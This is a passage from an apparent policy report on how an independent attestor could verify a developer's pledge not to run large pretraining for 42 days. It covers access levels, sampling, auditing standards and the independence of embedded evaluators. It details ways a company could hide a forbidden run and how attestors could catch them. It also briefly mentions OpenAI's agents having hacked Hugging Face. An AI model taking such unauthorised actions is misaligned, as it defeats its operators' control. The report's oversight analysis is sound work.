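Sampling by chip-hours comes second, with about 175 draws. For most draws, the attestor can start with ordinary documents: the code and saved models for a training job, and the customer's own records for a served request. Interviews with staff can resolve some of the rest.

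Re-running ranks third because it takes more preparation. From the first day, the developer has to record batch sizes, keep its training data in order and save its models often. Replaying customer requests is easier than repeating training. For training, the attestor could start with the largest jobs, such as the "rl-code" series, and extend the re-runs to other draws if it still has doubts after checking the documents. Reinforcement-learning jobs will be the hardest to repeat, but if the developer has kept the rollouts and their scores, the attestor can at least repeat the updates that used them.

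Limits on the connections between serving chips rank fourth. They could provide stronger evidence about 71.0 million chip-hours than any number of documents, but only if the developer can rearrange its network in time. A developer that already serves customers from small, separate groups of chips should rank them second. Signed messages from the chips rank fifth and are a useful check on identity where the hardware supports them.

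Network taps, the three-cluster system and zero-knowledge proofs aren't ready for a 42-day pledge that starts now. Shavit's snapshots would need new firmware, but Shavit also suggested that companies voluntarily publish hashes of their training transcripts, which needs no new hardware. This would give attestors real transcripts to practise on, and they could find out how closely an honest training run can be repeated before a pledge depends on repeating one. It wouldn't prove that a company had trained nothing else.

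## Deciding how much access the attestor needs

Most of the checks described so far need the developer's permission. For example, the attestor needs access to the log to sample chip-hours at random, and to the server room to clamp a probe around a cable. The developer will usually want to grant as little access as possible, so both sides need to know which statements the attestor could sign with a given amount of access.

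### Six rungs of access

The ladder below is an original synthesis for the invented 42-day pledge, not an established standard, and others might reasonably divide it differently. Each rung adds to the access on the rungs before it. "The run" means a pretraining run of more than 10^25 FLOP on the listed chips during the 42 days.

| What the developer grants | Strongest sentence the attestor could sign | How the pledge could still be false |
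|---|---|---|
| 1. A management letter | "Management has told us in writing that the run did not take place." | Management lied or didn't know. |
| 2. Summary tables | "The developer's figures add up and, if accurate, leave too few unexplained chip-hours for the run." | The developer counted the run as customer service. |
| 3. Exported raw logs | "The logs we received show no job, or series of linked jobs, declared as such a run." | The developer changed some labels or left out a scheduler. |
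| 4. Live read access to schedulers, telemetry and billing, with staff interviews | "We searched the systems ourselves, compared them and questioned staff, and found no sign of the run." | The developer kept consistent false records, including false chip readings. |
| 5. Samples and instruments chosen by the attestor | "In our opinion, the run did not take place." | The developer secretly passed weights between several smaller, permitted runs. |
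| 6. Continuous presence | "In our opinion, the run did not take place, and our staff found no plans for it or results from it." | A small group hid the same scheme from colleagues and the attestor. |

A management letter has some value because a named person is accountable if it is false. But the attestor's signature adds almost nothing to it, and a hurried reader may think it adds more. Summary tables are only slightly better. If 6.9 million of the 71.0 million chip-hours declared for customers had gone to the forbidden run, the table would still add up.

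Raw logs are harder to falsify because many details have to agree, but a run on 7,000 chips under a seven-day job limit would fill only six entries. The developer could hide the run by labeling those entries falsely from the start, and hourly hashes wouldn't prevent this.

With live access, the attestor decides what to ask. It could search for the origin of base-9 as soon as it noticed job 7215, or discover a scheduler that the developer had left out of its export. To deceive the attestor, the developer would now have to keep the scheduler, chip readings, storage logs and bills consistent, and the staff involved would have to keep quiet. That would be difficult, but the developer controls nearly all of these systems. The attestor can therefore report what its search found, but shouldn't yet give an opinion on whether the run took place.

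The fifth rung adds evidence that the developer doesn't produce, such as readings from the attestor's own power probes and re-runs on isolated chips. A developer could still cheat by splitting a forbidden pretraining run into smaller, permitted ones. Six permitted runs of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would together take about 8.3 million chip-hours, which fits within the 10.0 million declared for smaller experiments. If an employee carried the weights from each run to the next on a drive, the six would amount to one run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the pledge's threshold. Every chip-hour in the attestor's sample would look like part of a genuine small run, so the attestor also has to check which weights each run started from.

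Continuous presence adds fairly little for this pledge. It would help more with claims about purpose or intention, such as whether Anthropic had meant to start pretraining in November, or whether its researchers kept a new model out of capabilities work for 14 days. An evaluator with a desk in the office may also lack the access that the lower levels include. One who is there every day but can't query the scheduler knows less about the 42 days than a visitor who draws a random sample.

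The attestor should insist on the fifth rung before it signs an unconditional opinion on the pledge. The fourth might satisfy a competitor that mainly wants to know whether anyone found something suspicious. The attestor needs less access to verify the claim that customers received 70 percent of the chip-hours. Exported logs could be enough if large customers confirm their own usage and the attestor can measure how many tokens a chip serves per hour.

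### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has the best-developed published scale for comparison. It defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of a company's safety and security. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the highest level, they can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

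The proposal treats the first level as the peak of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The second level uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

These levels match the ladder only roughly, because they rate confidence in findings about a whole company, while the ladder ranks access for checking one claim about a list of chips. The fourth rung seems closest to the second level. The fifth rung goes beyond that level in one respect, since the attestor brings its own instruments. This is practical mainly because the pledge is so narrow. Even the sixth rung falls short of the highest level, because a determined group could still deceive the attestor.

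Brundage and colleagues would probably object to the narrowness. They warn against examining one component and treating the result as if it covered the whole organisation. A correct attestation for 100,000 chips could mislead readers if they took it to mean the company had stopped building larger models. Brundage and colleagues do say that auditors should have access to information about compute allocation and to staff interviews, in proportion to an audit's scope and level of assurance.

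### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's stay at Anthropic from August to October 2026 shows how much access a developer has been willing to give. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

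An unofficial German translation of METR's opening pages, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says that Anthropic shared measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, and forecasts for future models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

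So METR saw how Anthropic allocated compute, at least as totals for each kind of training. Scheduler logs are not on the translated list, but the list gives only examples, so METR may have seen some. It was studying the speed of research, though, and had little need for them. For checking a claim like the 42-day pledge, the described access amounts to summary tables plus the interviews from the fourth rung. METR might have noticed an unexpectedly large pretraining total, but probably not a pretraining run that Anthropic had recorded as something else.

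METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. The study shows how access can change an outsider's conclusion, though neither estimate is about whether a particular run took place.

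Brinsa writes that Anthropic's public risk report of August stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just below two but called a higher overall figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

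In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed an early-warning threshold.

METR had worked with much less when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and written answers to more than two dozen questions. That was enough for METR to criticise the report's reasoning. During the later stay, METR's understanding of what might hold back further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. More detail could likewise change an attestor's understanding of a summary table, even one the developer had prepared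 in good faith.

Anthropic's redactions were heavy, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The missing parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

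### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Anthropic treats its embedded evaluators as separate from that study. In October, it announced a deal to give METR staff "employee-like access", including hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as "model architectures", which it considered especially likely to leak.

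Internal tools could well include the job scheduler, but the newspaper's description doesn't mention scheduler logs or compute allocation, so an attestor would want the contract to name them. The exclusion of architectures would hinder checks on the 42-day pledge only for large jobs, or for jobs that might together form one run. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, a job on its own would need at least about 2.8 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, whatever the model's design.

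The size of the team may be a bigger limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six embedded people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and compares this with security audits in which two people find real problems in the few areas they have time to reach. Random sampling partly answers this objection, because it lets an attestor calculate how much they may have missed. The job is also much easier for six people if they only need to settle one claim about one kind of run.

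OpenAI first let outsiders in for specific tasks. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, staff from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, worked from OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

A separate pilot of embedded evaluation ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from each organisation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used company devices that never left the premises. The pilot examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's description of the access does not mention scheduler logs or compute allocation.

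OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings, according to Hindustan Times. But CNA reports that the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions, unlike in some earlier evaluations. They expected more transparency in future. An attestor should refuse to work without that right. If the developer could remove the sentence "we were not shown the third cluster" and forbid any mention of the removal, a signed attestation would be worse than no attestation.

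### Asking the staff

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, but they work better for concrete facts than for general impressions. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated the company's speed-up at about two times. An attestor who asked engineers whether the company had "really slowed down" would probably get equally unreliable answers.

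Better questions start from the records, such as who submitted job 7215, where base-9 came from, and what the 16,000 chips did after job 7102 failed. The attestor should choose whom to interview, and include the people who repair servers as well as the researchers management puts forward. A hidden run would probably break down dozens of times in six weeks, so the repair staff would have a good chance of noticing it. The attestor should interview colleagues separately, with no managers in the room, and ask them the same questions.

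Employees also have to believe they can answer safely. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three had helped investigate the hack.

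OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and repeats its commitment to embedding outside assessors. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher, and that its security staff found disappearing Signal messages with that person on some of the fired researchers' phones.

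The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to restrict outside oversight.

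OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would show which account is right. Either way, an engineer at another company might now hesitate before answering an attestor's question. The agreement should specify which channels staff may use, which subjects are off limits, and that nobody will be punished for answering through those channels. The attestor should keep its own record of each conversation, which would protect employees from vague accusations and help the developer trace a real leak.

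### Limiting what the attestor learns

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. A scheduler log shows how many chips each project gets and which experiments failed, so a competitor could learn where a company expects its next advance. CNA reports that AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Each additional account with access also gives thieves another way to break in. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and people hired to test their security.

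The simplest compromise is to let the attestor work on the developer's premises and take only results away. OpenAI's rule about devices wouldn't interfere with reading logs, and neither would an escort, who would have to leave during interviews. The attestor has to write its own queries and see the individual entries they return. The developer could review each query for security first, because hourly hashes would expose any later change to the records. If the developer's staff wrote the queries and handed over only totals, the attestor would have only the access described in the second rung.

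Masked project names let the attestor take a copy of the log away. The developer could replace each name with a code calculated from the name and a secret key:

code = hash(secret key, project name)

The same name always gives the same code, so the attestor can still see that six week-long jobs belong to one project, which would be hard if each job got a new code. The developer should send a hash of the key before the period starts, so that it can't change the key later. Even proper masking can hide evidence, because job 7215 looks suspicious only to someone who can read "base-9-step-41000". The attestor should therefore read the original names on site and take only the masked version away.

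For chips that serve customers, the developer can provide telemetry without the text that customers send or receive, because power and memory readings can show whether a chip is training without revealing conversations. Hourly averages would erase the rhythm that the power detectors rely on, so the attestor needs readings at a finer time resolution.

Training code, datasets and rollouts can stay sealed unless the attestor samples the chip-hours they belong to. The developer sends the attestor a hash of each record when it creates the record, and later opens only the records behind the sampled chip-hours. A sample of 175 chip-hours is fewer than two in every million. The basic log fields, such as times, numbers of chips and reasons for failure, should always stay open, because the attestor needs them to spot jobs that a random sample would miss.

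Brundage and colleagues suggest two further methods. The developer could show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This does the audit no harm if those people can tell their colleagues whether the material supports the claim. AI could also summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share directly. That is riskier, especially if the developer's own model writes the summaries, so the attestor should set the questions and compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

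Some restrictions would defeat the purpose of the attestation, whatever the developer's reasons for them. The developer therefore can't choose the sample, exclude a listed cluster, learn where the power probes are, or end the attestor's access before the 42 days are over.

A right to refuse individual requests, like the one Anthropic kept, can work if the attestor always counts a job it isn't allowed to examine as unexplained. Under the stricter margin worked out earlier, at most 1.7 million chip-hours could go unexplained. If the developer had explained all but 1.2 million, it could keep another 0.5 million secret. That would be just enough for an experiment on 1,000 chips for 20 days, but a single "rl-code" job would need more than twice the 0.5 million.

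## Choosing the attestor and writing the report

No matter how much an attestor has seen, readers can use its conclusion only if the wording is exact and the attestor has something to lose by being wrong. Accountants have rules for both, and an attestor of compute use could adopt most of them.

### Three forms an engagement can take

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, sets international rules for checks on almost anything except past financial figures, so it could apply to a developer's statement about how it uses its chips. The developer compares that use with agreed definitions and states the result. The attestor then gathers evidence and concludes whether the statement is free from material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to matter to readers. An attestor outside the accounting profession can follow the standard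 if it is bound by rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as the profession's.

American accountants use similar forms under different names, set by their professional body, the AICPA.

| Form | What the attestor does | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance ("examination" in the US) | Gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low | "In our opinion, the statement is correct." |
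| Limited assurance ("review" in the US) | Does less work and accepts a higher risk | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the statement is wrong." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out steps that others have chosen | A list of findings, with no overall conclusion |

For the 42-day pledge, reasonable assurance would require random samples, re-runs and the attestor's own power readings. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* lists characteristics that an examiner may need to check, and three apply well to a compute cluster. "Existence" would mean that the declared work took place, "completeness" that the developer didn't leave out any schedulers or chips, and "classification" that it didn't label training as inference.

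A limited-assurance attestor mostly questions staff and looks for figures that don't fit together. It could ask about the largest jobs and compare the total chip-hours with customers' bills. Questions alone are not enough, but under revisions the AICPA proposed in February 2026, the attestor would not have to obtain evidence that the information it uses is accurate and complete. This is a serious weakness for the pledge, because a rival would worry that the log is false or incomplete.

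With agreed-upon procedures, the reader makes the judgement. *AT Section 201*, from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, describes them as specific steps that help named parties evaluate a subject. A finding might read, "We drew 175 chip-hours at random. The saved code and output matched the job label for 171. The developer had no records for the other four." The attestor wouldn't say whether the four missing records matter or whether 175 draws were enough.

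The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) doesn't count an agreed-upon procedures report as assurance. Such a report may still be more useful than limited assurance to a rival with its own engineers, because the rival could help choose the procedures and then do its own calculations. An investor or a journalist would probably struggle to interpret the findings.

### When to qualify, refuse or leave

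An attestor may need to turn the work down at the start. CPA Academy, a training provider for accountants, notes that the criteria must be objective, relevant, measurable and available to the people who will use the report. A developer that only asks the attestor to confirm "we have slowed down" hasn't provided such criteria.

The attestor can reach four kinds of conclusion. It signs an unqualified conclusion if the evidence supports the whole statement, and a qualified one if a significant problem is confined to part of the subject. If it finds the forbidden run, it should sign an adverse conclusion, meaning that the statement is false. If it can't get enough evidence and a qualification wouldn't be adequate, the IAASB requires it to decline to conclude or, where the law allows, to withdraw.

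Under the proposed American rules for reviews, withdrawal is the preferred response when the missing evidence could hide errors that are both material and widespread. That makes sense for an accountant that doesn't want its name on a doubtful statement, but a quiet withdrawal would suit the developer, because rivals might never learn that anyone had looked. The two sides should therefore announce the engagement before the 42 days begin, and the contract should let the attestor publish that it withdrew, when, and why.

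### One date or a whole period

AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), an older version of the American rules, allows an attestor to report on a subject at one point in time or over a period. The two kinds of report need very different evidence. A report covering only the final day could confirm that the listed chips were present and that the software loaded on them was serving customers. The attestor could collect that evidence in one visit.

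The pledge needs a period report, because the whole cluster could complete the forbidden run in just under three days. An inspector who came once a week could find the cluster serving customers every time and miss the run. The attestor therefore needs records of every hour of the period, including any before it arrived, and it can't sign until it has examined the final day's records.

A developer may want an interim report after three weeks, perhaps to reassure investors. The attestor could write one, but should give the exact dates it covers and say that the developer has not yet completed the pledge. A report on whether the logging system was working would also be useful, but it wouldn't establish what the logs contained.

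### Three model conclusions

These conclusions are for the invented developer, with invented dates. The unqualified version might read:

> The developer states that, from 1 June to 12 July 2027 inclusive, no pretraining run used more than 10^25 FLOP on the 100,000 AI chips listed in the annex. We examined this statement to obtain reasonable assurance. In our opinion, it is correct in all material respects. We searched the developer's payment records for signs of other computing capacity, but our opinion covers only the listed chips.

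"Listed" limits the opinion most, since the opinion would still be correct if a run took place on any other chips. "Pretraining" leaves out reinforcement-learning training of any size, and the dates leave out work done on the same model in May. "In our opinion" and "reasonable assurance" mean that the attestor could be wrong. The report needs to explain "material", because the attestor can only estimate how many FLOP a job used. If its estimates could be wrong by 20 percent, it should list every pretraining job it estimates at more than about 8 × 10^24 FLOP and explain why it believes each stayed under the limit.

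A qualification is awkward for a claim about a single run. If the unexplained hours could hold the whole run, an "except for" clause takes back everything that the opinion gives. If they are well within the tolerable remainder, no qualification is needed. It works best between those two cases. Suppose the developer lost the records of a cluster of 4,000 chips:

> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of any undeclared training during 4.0 million chip-hours on cluster E, no pretraining run used more than 10^25 FLOP on the listed chips from 1 June to 12 July 2027, inclusive. The developer could not produce records for them. At the speed we measured, those chip-hours could have supplied 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half of the 10^25 threshold.

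The report should describe the "possible effects" of any limitation on the attestor's work. PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a rule for financial audits, forbids an auditor to write only that its opinion holds except for such a limitation, because this doesn't tell the reader what might be wrong with the accounts. Similarly, "except for the missing logs on cluster E" makes the problem sound clerical, so the attestor should add that the gap could hide "more than half of such a run", which lets a rival judge the danger. CPA Academy says that a qualified or adverse opinion should address the subject itself, even if the developer's own statement admits the problem. The attestor therefore can't avoid the qualification by certifying that the developer truthfully reported losing its logs.

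If cluster E had 7,000 chips, the missing hours could hold the entire run, and the attestor should decline to conclude. It should also decline if the developer cuts off its access:

> The developer ended our access to its job records at the end of 30 June, twelve days before the period closed. The listed chips could have supplied 28.8 million chip-hours in those twelve days, enough for four pretraining runs of 10^25 FLOP. We could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion on the developer's statement, so we express none.

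"We express none" doesn't mean that the attestor suspects a run. But a developer might quote only the parts of the report where nothing looked wrong, so the attestor should put the paragraph containing those words at the top and forbid the developer from publishing extracts without it.

### Who could sign

The attestor has to understand clusters, be free to report bad news and face consequences if it is careless. For some readers it also has to be credible in another country. This rough comparison suggests that no existing kind of organisation is strong on all four.

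| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Liability | Credibility abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Strong on evidence and reports, but would need chip specialists | Professional rules help, but the developer usually pays | A licence, insurance and other clients to lose | Good between companies, weaker between rival states |
| Consulting firm | May know AI systems well, with less practice in assurance | Often sells other services to AI companies | Mainly what its contract provides | Depends on its other business |
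| Non-profit evaluator | Strong on models and training | Can refuse payment, but needs the developer's cooperation | Few assets, so mainly its reputation | Good among researchers, uncertain with governments |
| Cloud provider | Knows its own hardware best | Poor, since the developer is its customer | Contracts and its own shareholders | Weak if its home government could put pressure on it |
| Government body | Varies, but a law could let it demand records | Good towards the company, poor towards its own country's interests | Usually hard to sue | Good with allies, poor with rivals |
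| Team approved by both rivals | Can combine specialists | Each side can veto the other's choices | The agreement has to create it | Probably the best available |

An accounting firm that lacks chip specialists can hire them, as IAASB's rules expressly allow. Its financial dependence on the client is harder to fix. Tech Policy Press cites Enron, an energy company whose collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions, as a warning about auditors who depend financially on the companies they check. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. Such a fund could pay the attestor of the 42-day pledge a fixed fee, regardless of the findings.

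Non-profits can have ties to AI companies other than payment. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free use of products give it a reason to stay on good terms. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with other AI company staff. METR has a policy for handling such conflicts. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. A ban on all personal ties might leave nobody competent to do the work, so disclosure and a mixed team seem more practical.

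Evaluators also have little bargaining power. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An attestor that accepted similar terms would be present for less than a tenth of the pledge period.

A government body could do better if a law gave it access, but governments can also keep secrets. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier AI systems, a process its letter calls confidential. A foreign rival couldn't judge an attestation produced under rules it hadn't seen. Working with an ally's institute is also complicated. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego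 organu* reports that the Trump administration blocked the transfer of American models to Britain's AI Security Institute, then lifted the ban about a month after the September accord.

For two competing companies, the most convincing choice would probably be an accounting firm that signs the report, hires technical staff from a non-profit, and lets the rival company reject any member of the team. Two rival states would need more, such as equal numbers of inspectors from each side and specialists from a third country to settle disputes.

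### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic instead chose the consulting firm Accenture to provide its embedded evaluators, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The evaluators will test models and their safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. The announcement doesn't mention compute records, but it says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which could reasonably include a commitment to delay training.

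Accenture already had a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that it and Accenture would form a business group built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both companies makes Accenture less likely to favour either, but gives it a reason to keep both happy.

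On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and that no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

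Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Nothing published suggests that it fails the other two, since a company can pay an evaluator directly without making the payment depend on the findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also notes the mismatch with the letter. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

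Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and says the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. It is funding Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long run. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that the arrangement isn't exclusive, and that Anthropic was discussing pilots with non-profits, including METR, that would cover their own costs.

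The size of the conflict is debatable. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's goodwill. But the managers who run the Claude business might still press colleagues not to embarrass a partner. Accenture could reduce this risk by giving those managers no say in the evaluators' pay or promotion and by publishing the rules that separate the two groups. Even then, a rival would have good reason to prefer another signatory for a compute attestation, or at least to want METR to sign as well.

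### What the law adds

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can already sue a company if its prospectus misstates an important fact or leaves something out that makes it misleading. This covers what Anthropic wrote about its training delay, if the delay matters to investors. Section 11 doesn't require the company to let an attestor see its compute records. Lawyers could demand the records in a lawsuit, but usually only after investors had lost money, and a rival that owned no shares would have no claim.

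The attestor could also be liable under the same law. If the developer included the attestation in a prospectus with the attestor's consent, investors could sue the attestor as an expert over that part. The attestor would have a defence if it had investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what it signed. Outside a prospectus, its liability depends largely on its contract, and a rival not named in the contract may have no right to compensation. The contract should therefore name the intended readers and state how much the attestor would owe them for a careless report.

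The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. Its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR. The promise is voluntary, and TVN24 reports that the document has no means of enforcement. As reported, the accord doesn't cover compute records, although a company could ask its auditor to examine them.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors register with the state. This could help readers check an attestor's standing, but it wouldn't give the attestor access to scheduler logs. SB 813, introduced the same year, would let approved private bodies certify how developers manage AI risks. Certification would cover compute records only if the certifying body required it. An auditor could complete the work a law requires without opening a scheduler log, unless the law names compute records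 or requires an audit of promises that depend on them. An attestor should check Illinois's SB 315 for either provision.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have outside experts evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). The writer expects the act to create a market for independent verification, which could give developers more attestors to choose from, but a safety framework might not mention a training pause. For now, the attestor of the 42-day pledge should get its access through a contract rather than rely on any of these laws.

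### How a rival should read the report

A rival should read the annex before the opinion. If it knows from suppliers or the press that the developer rents a large cluster in Texas, and the annex lists nothing there, the rest of the report may not matter much. It should then compare the report's dates and definition of pretraining with the developer's public promises, because a developer can announce a pause in all training and commission an attestation of a much narrower claim.

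Only a conclusion worded "in our opinion" requires the attestor to have tested the records thoroughly, though "nothing came to our attention" can look equally reassuring in a press release. A report that lists findings without a conclusion may also be good work, provided nobody presents it as a certificate.

The report should give the unexplained chip-hours, the speed assumed for each type of chip and the size of the largest jobs. The rival's engineers can then check the arithmetic and decide for themselves whether a training run would fit in the unexplained chip-hours, perhaps using a more pessimistic speed. They should also check that the attestor sampled chip-hours rather than jobs, and that the developer couldn't predict the sample.

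The report can leave out project names, model designs and customers' identities, since a rival doesn't need them. The rival needs to know which requests the developer refused, how the attestor counted the chip-hours involved, and which cases were doubtful, such as a long fine-tuning job that the attestor decided wasn't pretraining. If a developer with 100,000 chips had no doubtful cases in six weeks, the attestor may not have checked carefully.

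The attestor should disclose in the report who paid for the work, what other business it does with the developer, and whether the developer could change the text. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and that METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this, so readers can take it into account. If a compute attestation doesn't include this information, the rival should ask the attestor whether the developer removed anything, and treat a refusal to answer as a reason not to rely on the report.
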